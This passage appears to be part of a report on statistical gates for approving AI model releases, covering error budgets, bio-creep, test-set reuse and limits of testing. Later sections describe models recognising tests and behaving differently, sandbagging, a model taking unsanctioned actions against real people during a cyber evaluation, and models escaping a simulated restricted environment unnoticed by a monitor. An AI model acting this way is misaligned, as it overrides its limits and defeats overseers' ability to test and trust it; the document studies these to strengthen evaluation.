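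Most later methods control a closely related quantity, the false discovery rate. This is the expected proportion of rejections that are wrong, counted as zero if nothing is rejected. In a release process, it is the expected proportion of approved versions that are dangerous. It can be much higher than the error rate of each test. Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2018), in *SAFFRON*, imagine a company that runs 1,000 experiments at the 5% level and makes 80 discoveries, 50 of which are false.

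LORD is one of the standard methods for controlling this proportion when tests arrive one at a time. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, give an improved version, often called LORD++. The developer chooses

- q, the tolerated proportion of wrong approvals
- w₀, the starting budget, which is at most q
- γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on, a decreasing series of shares that add up to 1

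If τ₁ is the number of the first approved version, τ₂ the number of the second, and so on, the miss rate allowed for version t is

w₀γₜ + (q − w₀)γₜ₋τ₁ + q(γₜ₋τ₂ + γₜ₋τ₃ + …)

Only approvals before version t count. The first term comes from the starting budget. The other terms come from the budget each approval adds, which is divided among later versions in the same shares, beginning with the next version.

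The table uses q = 5%, w₀ = 2.5% and shares of 1/[k(k + 1)], which are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on.

| Version | From starting budget | From first approval | From second approval | Miss rate allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | – | – | 1.25% | Held back |
| 2 | 0.42% | – | – | 0.42% | Approved |
| 3 | 0.21% | 1.25% | – | 1.46% | Approved |
| 4 | 0.12% | 0.42% | 2.50% | 3.04% | Held back |
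| 5 | 0.08% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 1.12% | Held back |
| 6 | 0.06% | 0.12% | 0.42% | 0.60% | Held back |

Without the extra error allowance from earlier approvals, the decreasing series would give version 4 only 0.25%. After the second approval, LORD++ gives it about twelve times as much. Three failures in a row then use up most of the allowance that the approvals added.

The rule works because the expected number of misses cannot exceed the sum of the allowed miss rates. LORD++ keeps this sum below q times the number of approvals, so the estimated proportion of wrong approvals stays below q. The first approval adds less to the allowed sum than later ones do because the proportion's denominator is 1 whether there have been no approvals or one. The proof that LORD++ controls the false discovery rate requires independent results, though *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021)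 extends it to some positively correlated ones.

LORD++ deducts every test's level from the error budget as if the version were dangerous, which wastes budget if most versions are safe. SAFFRON uses the p-values to estimate how many versions are dangerous. A version exactly at the danger threshold has a p-value above 0.5 about half the time, while a clearly safe version rarely does. SAFFRON therefore deducts nothing when the p-value is 0.5 or less and twice the test's level when it is higher. In the STAMPEDE analysis, SAFFRON approved two treatments and could have tested the next at 1.65%. LORD++ approved none, so it gained no budget, and its next test would have been at 0.02%.

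*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and workflows. Its method, TRUST, uses a share of the remaining budget on each update and allows a higher error rate as approvals accumulate. The tolerated proportion was 30%, and the guarantee counts an approval as wrong only if it reduces the average score by at least 10 percentage points. The figures in the table use a stricter definition, which includes any update that failed to improve the agent. They are averages over three benchmarks and two models, with 30 proposed updates per run.

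| Rule for accepting updates | Wrong approvals | Real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 45.6% | 51% |
| Test each update separately | 1.1% | 8% |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14% |

TRUST accepted more improvements than separate tests did, and the agents ended with higher scores, but it did not make fewer errors. It also rejected most real improvements. Of two methods that controlled the familywise error rate, one approved no updates and the other approved three in all runs combined.

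### When a proportion is the wrong target

Limiting the proportion of wrong approvals makes sense if the harm from each mistake is bounded and reversible, as when a developer can quickly roll back any release. If 5% of the developer's approvals are wrong, releasing new versions is still worthwhile on average as long as a wrong approval does less than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good.

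When a harm is irreversible, the proportion of approvals that are misses matters little, since one miss may do all the damage. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that could help with biological weapons, 99 safe releases cannot make up for it. Yet a limit on the false discovery rate allows more misses as safe releases accumulate. At a limit of 5%, a developer with 20 approvals can expect up to one miss, and a developer with 200 can expect up to ten.

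When most versions are safe, meeting the 5% target does not in itself show that a gate stops any dangerous ones. If 5 out of 100 versions are dangerous, a developer that approves all 100 without testing is wrong in 5% of its approvals. LORD++ would not allow this, because it never permits a miss rate above 5% at any one gate.

Developers can also abuse earned budget. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues warn of "piggybacking", in which a run of successes makes later tests too lenient. In the example, ten approvals in a row raise the miss rate allowed for the eleventh version to 4.5%, compared with 0.04% under the decreasing series. A developer could submit ten trivial updates that are certain to pass and then test a much riskier model at the lenient level. The researchers' remedy is to give approvals less weight as they age. They also let more important tests count for more, but the result is still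 an average, which does not rule out a single disastrous release.

Yao and colleagues note that drug trials meant to confirm that a treatment works usually have to control the familywise error rate. They also cite an argument that controlling the false discovery rate instead does not comply with current regulatory policy.

The number of versions also matters. Robertson and colleagues find that these methods are most powerful with more than 1,000 tests and may offer little advantage with a few dozen. *Online error control for platform trials* (Robertson, 2022) reports more favourable results, with noticeably more power than equal division and far fewer familywise errors than uncorrected testing. Still, an AI developer that releases ten major models a year would have few chances to gain error budget. It could set a maximum number of major models and divide a familywise error budget equally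 among them, then use LORD or SAFFRON for the hundreds of small, reversible updates to prompts and tools. The two groups need separate budgets so that approving small updates cannot make the test of a major model more lenient.

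## Gradual decline across a chain of approved versions

An error budget limits how often a developer approves a version that fails the standard. It does not prevent gradual decline if the standard allows each version to be slightly worse than the one before.

Suppose the file-deletion gate compares each new version with the last approved one and accepts a deletion rate up to one percentage point higher, which is the non-inferiority margin. The null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by more than the margin, so a type I error is a miss. If the first version deletes files in 2% of tasks and each of the next eight raises the rate by a full point, the last one deletes files in 10% of tasks, which is the dangerous level.

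A sound test rarely approves a version that is a full point worse, but it often approves versions with smaller losses. With about 3,400 tasks per version, the test can limit the chance of approving such a version to 5% and still pass an equally good version 90% of the time. A version that is half a point worse then passes about 40% of the time. If the developer keeps proposing versions that are each half a point worse than the last approved one, and keeps their chance of passing constant by enlarging the test as deletions become more common, about 40 proposals lead to 16 approvals. Those 16 half-point losses also raise the deletion rate from 2% to 10%.

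None of these 16 approvals is an error, because each version was within the margin. A perfect test with unlimited data would have approved all 40 proposals. Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep.

The original gate avoids gradual decline because every version has to meet the same absolute threshold. Exempting models that are similar to an approved one can cause it, unless the approved model has had a full assessment of its own, as the EU's code of practice requires.

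### Bio-creep in drug trials

Researchers run non-inferiority trials when an effective treatment already exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. Doctors may accept a small loss of effectiveness if a new drug is cheaper or has milder side effects. In *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, Fleming (2008) showed how wide margins cause bio-creep, a term statisticians were already using.

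His example is an antibiotic that cures 80% of patients. With a margin of 15 percentage points, a trial of 300 patients has a 90% chance of accepting an equally good drug. It also has an 18% chance of accepting a drug that cures only 70%, which leaves 50% more patients uncured. After two or three generations of such trials, ineffective drugs could reach the market. A margin of 10 points requires 672 patients if the drugs are equally good, but only 374 if the new one is 3 points better. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* notes that researchers may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials.

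Fleming also describes a chain of drugs given to patients with fever and few white blood cells, in case they have a fungal infection. Regulators approved the first drug in the 1970s based on trials with fewer than 100 patients, which did not reliably show a benefit. The second drug matched the first, and both succeeded in 49% of patients. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, against 30.1% for the second drug in the same trial. The rates differ so much between the trials partly because the trials defined persistent fever differently. The confidence interval allowed for a loss of up to 12 percentage points, so voriconazole would have passed with a margin of 15. An advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the evidence inadequate in 2001. If the FDA had approved voriconazole under a lenient margin, a fourth drug would have needed only to come close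 to voriconazole.

Careless testing makes bio-creep worse by making two treatments look more alike than they are. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting the new one can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Testing a release on tasks that are too easy has a similar effect, because it shrinks the measured difference between two versions.

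Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of drug trials. Each chain began with a placebo-controlled trial of an effective drug, followed by ten non-inferiority trials in which a new drug had to retain at least half of the current standard's benefit. A new drug became the standard only if its estimated benefit was also higher than the standard's. When each drug's effect stayed constant over time, bio-creep was rare. Even in the worst setting, only 6% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug.

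The results were worse when the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell from 95% to 45% over the chain, with up to 16% of chains approving an ineffective drug. Larger trials helped less in this case because old estimates of the standard's benefit no longer applied. The chains that approved an ineffective drug also tended to start with a larger overestimate of the first drug's benefit.

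In one of these settings, no chain approved an ineffective drug when new drugs came from a pool of fixed average quality, but 23% of chains did when the average new drug was slightly worse than the current standard at the time. The second case is closer to software development, because developers usually build a new version from the current one, so a loss in one version can carry over to the next.

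### Approval policies for medical AI

In 2019, the FDA proposed letting manufacturers update medical AI software under a procedure agreed in advance, without a separate review of every change. It did not specify how that procedure should decide which updates to approve. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) compared six possible policies in simulations.

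The simulated software decides whether a patient has a disease. Its sensitivity is the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update is acceptable if it is at most five percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one. One policy approves every update, and another approves none. Two others test each update at the 5% significance level, one against the last approved model and the other against the first. The remaining two control the number or proportion of bad approvals over time.

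One simulation was designed to produce bio-creep. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Each update was acceptable on its own, but two in a row made the model worse on both measures. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 time points, then alternated between ten time points of decline and ten of improvement. In a third, every proposed model was four points better on both measures than the last approved model.

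The table gives the sensitivity of the approved models, averaged over 50 runs, from the study's 2019 preprint. Specificity was within about half a point of these figures.

| Policy | Slow decline, after 200 time points | Alternating, after 100 time points | Large improvements, average over 20 time points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve every update | No better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
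| Compare with the last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the first model | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Limit the proportion of bad approvals | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the slow decline, the policy that compared updates only with the last approved model accepted about nine updates per run and lost about seven points on both measures. The two error-controlling policies accepted about one update and lost about one point.

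Comparing every update with the first model worked equally well in that simulation but badly in the alternating one. The first model in the alternating simulation had a sensitivity of only about 70%, so once the software had improved, versions much worse than the current one could still pass. This policy accepted more than 40 updates per run and lost much of the earlier improvement.

### How the error-controlling policies work

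Feng, Emerson and Simon count an approval as bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any model approved earlier. The policy that limits the number of bad approvals works as follows:

1. A candidate must prove acceptable compared with every model approved so far. If the tests make no errors, no approved model is ever more than five points below the best earlier one on either measure, however long the chain.
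2. The comparisons run from the oldest approved model to the newest and stop at the first failure, a procedure called gate-keeping. Each comparison can use the candidate's full error allowance. A bad candidate has to pass at least one comparison that it should fail, and additional comparisons only make approval harder.
3. Only data collected after the developer proposed the candidate count, so the developer cannot have fitted the candidate to them. The policy uses alpha spending to look at these data several times.
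4. The error allowances of all tests that ended within the last 15 time points must add up to at most 20%. Once a test is older than that, its share becomes available again.

The policy that limits the proportion of bad approvals adds a form of alpha-investing. The developer earns extra budget only when a model proves better than the previous benchmark, not for every approval. Otherwise, the developer could earn budget by alternating between two equally good models.

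The refilling budget prevents alpha-death, but an allowance of 20% per 15 time points still permits between two and three bad approvals on average over 200 time points. Feng, Emerson and Simon conclude that no such policy can control errors indefinitely without greatly slowing improvement. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

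### The cost of caution, and changing conditions

When every proposal was a large improvement, all the policies that allowed updates ended at about 80% sensitivity. The error-controlling policies took longer to get there, so their average over the run was between one and two points lower than that of the policy that compared updates only with the last model. (The text of the study puts the difference between the final models at 4%, but the results table in the preprint shows them almost level.)

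Testing lowered sensitivity more when a developer kept retraining its model on new data, so that most updates were small improvements. Approving every update gave an average sensitivity of 92% over 40 time points. Comparing each update with the last approved model gave 84%, and the error-controlling policies gave about 83%. Most of the loss came from testing small improvements at all, and the stricter error control added only about one percentage point.

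The policies fail when the relative merit of the models changes over time. In the last simulation, performance rose and fell in waves, and each proposed model was worse on average than the approved one. When the performance of both models rose and fell together, the policy that limits the number of bad approvals almost never accepted the worse one. When one rose while the other fell, the model that was worse on average was temporarily better, and the policy often approved it using data that soon went out of date. After 100 time points, the approved models had a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% if the developer had never updated. Part of this gap depends on where in the wave the simulation ended, and averaged over the whole run, the figures were 69% and 71%.

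Such a reversal could happen with AI models if attackers find a trick that works on the new version but not the old one. Feng, Emerson and Simon recommend tracking all previously proposed models and checking that their order stays reasonably stable before relying on these policies.

### The FDA's change control plans

US law now allows device manufacturers to make updates under a plan agreed in advance. *Indeterminate Change* (Lenz, Baumhardt and Javitt, 2024) traces the legal basis to a 2022 act of Congress that made it easier for manufacturers to change devices already on the market. The FDA published guidance for AI devices on December 4, 2024, and a final version on August 18, 2025, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025).

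The final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission. In its December 2024 text, the FDA asks manufacturers to define acceptance criteria in advance and warns that departing from an authorised plan can lead to legal action.

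The rules also contain a partial safeguard against bio-creep. Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If that existing device has a change control plan, the FDA requires a comparison with the version it authorised before any changes under the plan. A competitor therefore cannot compare its device with a version that has declined through unreviewed updates. But once the FDA has cleared a modified device in a new submission, that device can serve as the standard for others, so the chain can continue, though only through versions that the FDA has reviewed.

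Apple's plan for the Apple Watch feature that detects irregular heart rhythms also uses a fixed reference. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that the plan includes tests of whether changed versions are equivalent to the authorised version, 2.0. StarFish Medical, which advises device makers, says the impact assessment should compare the modified model with the original and consider the combined effect of all changes. Assessing each change separately could miss how several small losses add up.

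### Reusing the same test set

A fixed reference does not help if the test results become misleading. This can happen when a developer tests many versions on the same tasks, because it learns from each result and may keep changes that happen to do well on those particular tasks.

Suppose the current model deletes files in 2% of tasks. The developer tries 20 modified versions on the same 1,000 test tasks and keeps the best one. If all 20 really delete files in 3% of tasks and their results vary independently, the best will score about 2%. The developer will see no decline, although the new version deletes files 50% more often than the current one. On new tasks, its rate would be close to 3%. If the versions behaved alike, their scores would vary less, and the best score would understate the true rate by less.

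In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues simulated a developer who deliberately exploits a reused test set. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes and learned only whether each one passed a test on the same 100 cases. If a change passed, the developer went further in the same direction.

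With each test at the 10% level, 75% of runs approved at least one inferior model. Performance was measured by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk score than a healthy one. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had improved by at least 0.02, although it had fallen by 0.025 on average. Methods that corrected for reuse kept the chance of any bad approval at or below 10%.

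This developer was unusually determined to exploit the test. Feng, Pennello and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that reuse does less harm in practice, because developers rarely try to overfit and successive models tend to be similar. However, an automated system that proposes changes and keeps whatever scores best carries out much the same search, even if the developer doesn't intend to overfit.

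Recent AI evaluations show both selection and overfitting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Users cast new votes for each variant, so the variants could not memorise the test, but picking the highest scorer among many still favours one that scored well by luck. Reusing a fixed benchmark adds the risk of overfitting, as in the 2026 experiment by Sun and colleagues described earlier.

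### Limiting what a developer learns from a test

One way to reuse a test set safely is to reveal less about the results. The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine learning competitions, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set amount. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Suppose the best published deletion rate is 2% and the required improvement is one percentage point. If the developer tries 20 versions that are no better, the luckiest will typically score about 1.2% on 1,000 tasks. The Ladder does not publish this score, so the developer cannot tell which version was lucky. But the developer also learns nothing about real improvements of less than a percentage point.

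The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in the same year, adds random noise. The developer can examine the training data freely but can only query the separate test data, called the holdout. If both sets give about the same answer, the method returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout. If the answers differ noticeably, it returns the holdout result with some noise and counts that answer against a limit. The developer finds out when it has overfitted to the training data but has little opportunity to overfit to the holdout.

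Both approaches have mathematical guarantees, but Feng, Pennello and colleagues note that the guarantees can require enormous test sets or large amounts of noise. Their own methods reveal only whether each version passed, like the method for reused test sets described earlier. Dividing the error budget equally among all the tests that could arise, however, makes each test very strict. With 15 tests in a row and a 10% budget, each of the 32,767 possible tests would get about 0.0003%.

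When a version passes its test, the methods therefore reassign that test's share of the error budget to later tests. If the version was good, approving it used none of the permitted risk. If it was bad, the series already contains an error, so further errors cannot raise the chance of at least one. The methods also take into account that similar versions tend to get similar results. The most powerful method requires developers to specify in advance how they expect to update the model, and is less strict with versions that stay close to that plan.

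In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 possible updates, most of them real improvements, dividing the budget equally led to two approved updates on average. Passing on the budget raised the average to 4.5, and the most powerful method raised it to 5.5. The final AUC was 0.80 with the most powerful method and 0.75 with equal division. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive care data, where the models predicted dangerously low blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

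### Fresh, sealed tests

A developer can avoid these corrections by testing each version on new tasks that nobody involved in building it has seen. After deciding whether to approve a version, the developer can add the used tasks to the development data and test the next version on a new sealed set. The FDA similarly recommends that test data for medical devices be independent of the data used to build the model and generally come from different sites.

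New tasks stop a version from being fitted to its test, but the developer still needs an error budget for the series. If an outside group runs its tasks on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to record them, so the group should not assume they will still be secret when it tests the next version.

Changing the tasks makes scores harder to compare unless the developer also runs earlier versions on the new set, as OpenAI did when it updated its alignment evaluations. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* applies the same idea in medicine. It avoids bio-creep by comparing all the candidate treatment lengths in one trial instead of shortening the treatment step by step.

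Testing the latest version against all earlier ones is much easier with software than with drugs, because no patient has to take an outdated treatment. Testing the latest version and ten earlier ones on 3,400 tasks each takes 37,400 runs. The developer can then measure any accumulated decline directly, such as a rise in file deletions from 2% of the new tasks with the first version to 5% with the latest, even if no single step exceeded the margin.

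## Errors that more testing does not remove

Fresh, sealed tasks prevent a developer from fitting a model to its test, but the model may still behave differently in the test than in use. The error rates calculated so far cover only sampling error, the chance that a limited number of tasks gives a misleading count. Running more tasks reduces sampling error, but not the errors that arise when the test lacks the conditions in which the model fails or when the graders cannot see the failure.

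### The ceiling on evidence from clean results

Suppose a share q of dangerous models passes every trial of a given test. These models might recognise the test, for example, or fail only in tasks longer than any it contains. All other dangerous models delete files in a fraction p of the test tasks. The probability that a dangerous model completes n tasks without a deletion is then

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

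As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same, so this probability never falls below q. The corresponding probability for a safe model is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio in favour of safety never exceeds 1/q.

If q is 2%, the ceiling is 50. A developer who initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 10% has odds of 9 to 1 in favour of safety before the test and at most 450 to 1 after it, so the chance of danger cannot fall below 1 in 451, or about 0.2%. The table assumes that p is 10% and that safe models never delete files, which is the most favourable case.

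| Clean tasks | Chance of danger if no dangerous model is sure to pass | Chance of danger if 2% of dangerous models always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 29 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 60 | 0.02% | 0.24% |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 0.22% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.22% |

The SPRT's stated miss rate leaves q out. In the earlier example, with deletion rates of 1% for a safe model and 3% for a dangerous one, a model with no deletions passes after 224 tasks. The calculated likelihood ratio is then 97 to 1 in favour of safety. If 2% of dangerous models always pass, the correct ratio is only 5 to 1, and the real miss rate is 2% + 98% × 1%, or about 3%. Stricter bounds hardly help:

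| Stated miss rate | Clean tasks needed | Real miss rate if 2% always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 224 | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 336 | 2.1% |
| 0.01% | 449 | 2.0% |

E-values have the same weakness. The betting test limits how often it misses models that delete files in at least 10% of the test tasks, but this limit doesn't cover a model that deletes files only in real use. In the public-weights example, the developer cut the tolerated miss rate to 0.017% by requiring 103 clean tasks, but with q at 2%, the real miss rate would still be about 2%.

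A model can also pass by recognising that most of the tasks are tests. Suppose it behaves well in the 90% of tasks it recognises and deletes files in 10% of the rest. Its deletion rate in the test is then 1%, and it passes the 89-task gate 99.8% of the time. A larger test would only measure this misleading rate more precisely.

### Models that recognise tests

Most tests are easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 records of the model's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from six kinds of evaluation as tests, and 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 itself wrote that it was in an evaluation in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in the two groups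 of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of cases in real use.

Smaller open models are worse at telling tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 models with public weights, and 24 of them did this better than chance. The best model scored 0.714 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and humans scored 0.819. Training models to follow instructions mattered more than their size. A model may also register the difference without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier that read the internal activations of six open models scored above 0.7 on the same scale at separating test prompts from ordinary ones.

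Recognizing a test makes a gate blind only if the model also behaves differently, and there is less evidence on that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reviewed transcripts of the model's audits with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the readouts linked the model's belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look safer or less safe. Without that information, the 43% figure is not enough to derive q.

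A model that thinks it is in a simulation may also take more risks, because it believes nobody real will be harmed. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with live internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

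Newer models behaved better in this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or better recognition of tests. Both explanations predict good behavior in the test, so running it more times cannot show which is correct.

### Capability hidden by a small testing budget

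A test of dangerous capabilities can miss a capable model if it stops each attempt too soon. In an AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, allowing between 5 million and 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. In the main experiment, the allowance was 10 to 1,000 times the usual one. The models could also summarise their earlier work to free up space and submit up to 999 answers, and in some runs they were told whether an answer was correct.

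On several benchmarks, including ones for advanced mathematics and work in a computer terminal, scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A fixed budget can therefore understate capability more with each generation, which makes a gate that uses it less sensitive. The gains varied widely between benchmarks, so no single factor would correct old scores. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve over a range of budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not reached the model's limit.

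Suppose a model never completes a dangerous task within 1 million tokens but completes it 30% of the time within 10 million. A thousand attempts at the smaller budget would give an upper bound of 0.3% on its success rate. Ten attempts at the larger budget would reveal the capability 97% of the time and use a tenth of the tokens. A developer can therefore use the tokens it saves by stopping tests early to run longer attempts.

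Tasks that are too easy cause a similar problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to provide one, and repeating them would not have helped. METR still judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

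### Failures that need long tasks or several agents

Some failures occur only after many steps. If an agent starts to ignore its restrictions after several hundred steps, ten thousand tests of 50 steps each will never reveal it, even though they total half a million steps. For example, OpenAI's model for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed.

In AISI's July incident, agents worked by themselves on a multi-step task to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs across several models, of which 10 involved sustained unsanctioned action on the live internet. Nine of these were Mythos 5's, and the other models together had one in 79 runs. AISI's security team discovered the problem through unusual data transfers. An agent's success at retrieving the data does not show whom it harmed along the way, so a test that scores only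 success can be run thousands of times without measuring the agent's conduct.

A test may also miss errors that occur only when several agents work together. For example, one agent might delete files because it mistakes another agent's message for the user's permission. A test with a single agent contains no such messages, so running it more times would not detect this error. The developer has to test the combination it plans to release, with the same number of agents and the same tools and permissions.

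### Declining visibility of model reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and graders use it to detect intentions that the actions alone do not reveal. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a new opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still reported that models had little control over what their written reasoning contained.

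By December, AISI had found the opposite trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, gives figures from the study:

- Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about 6 minutes.
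- Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over very long texts.
- Researchers told models to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models.

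The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so it is about 16% of all runs. The researchers also used a pre-release version without safeguards. Nearly all escapes that needed the most complex actions were detected. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the future. Better pretraining helps models reason without writing, and reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write.

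A model can appear safer than its predecessor because graders detect less of its misbehavior. Suppose two successive versions both deceive users in 4% of tasks, but graders detect 90% of the cases in the older version and 45% in the newer one. The measured rate falls from 3.6% to 1.8%, although the true rate is unchanged. Testing more tasks would make this apparent improvement more statistically significant.

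### Signs that a gate is blind

If safe models typically delete files in about 2% of tasks, a long run without a deletion is a warning sign, because even a safe model would be unlikely to produce one. Suppose 2% of dangerous models never delete files during testing (q = 2%) and the rest delete files in 10% of tasks. The likelihood ratio in favour of safety then peaks at about 14.5 after 51 clean tasks and falls from there. After 194 clean tasks it drops below 1, which means the clean record makes danger more likely than it seemed before the test. The new model might instead be much safer than its predecessors, but the developer would need another kind of evidence to show that.

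Another sign is that results change when only the test conditions change, for example when the developer raises the token budget or replaces exam-style questions with real requests. Serious failures found outside the test are stronger evidence, and should reduce confidence in the models that have already passed. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Its August risk report also lists as a limitation that recognition of tests "may be more prevalent than we believe".

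### Planting models known to be bad

A developer can measure q directly by sending the gate models known to be dangerous and counting how many pass. The developer can train these models to have the fault in question and mix them with ordinary candidates, so that the testers do not know which are which. The fault should be no more obvious than the ones the gate is meant to catch.

The rule of three applies again, with models in place of tasks. If the gate catches every planted model, the upper bounds on q at 95% confidence are as follows:

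| Planted models, all caught | Upper bound on q | Likelihood ratio that clean results can reliably reach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4 |
| 29 | 10% | 10 |
| 59 | 5% | 20 |
| 149 | 2% | 50 |

Testing twenty variants of one model with the same fault provides much less evidence than testing twenty independent models. Models given a fault on purpose may also be easier to catch than ones that become dangerous by accident. *Auditing games* also use deliberately planted problems, with one team preparing the models and another trying to find what is hidden. AISI published one in December 2025 to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

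Evaluators can test monitors, as well as gates, on known cases. AISI ran a cheating monitor on examples of cheating that its staff had identified by hand, to estimate how many the monitor would miss. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar check on a much larger scale. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, but it had overlooked some transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a simpler filter had flagged. This scan found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but finding four out of four is consistent with a miss rate of up to 53%. All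 four incidents also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the scan detects other kinds.

### Combining different kinds of test

A second test raises the ceiling only if it catches some of the dangerous models that the first always passes. Suppose the file-deletion test always passes 2% of dangerous models, and an examination of the models' internal activations always misses a fifth of those. Together, the two tests always miss 0.4% of dangerous models, and the ceiling rises from 50 to 250. If the examination misses all of the 2%, the ceiling stays at 50.

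The second test should therefore remove a likely reason the first test would miss a problem. Real requests lack many of the cues that mark a test, larger budgets reveal hidden capability, and checks on files and network traffic do not depend on what the model writes. The developer should also plant known-bad models in the combined process to measure how often the tests miss the same problems.

### Deployment Simulation

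A developer can also forecast how often a model will misbehave after release and then check the forecast. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed a method for this, Deployment Simulation, which works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
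3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use automated graders to count the known kinds.
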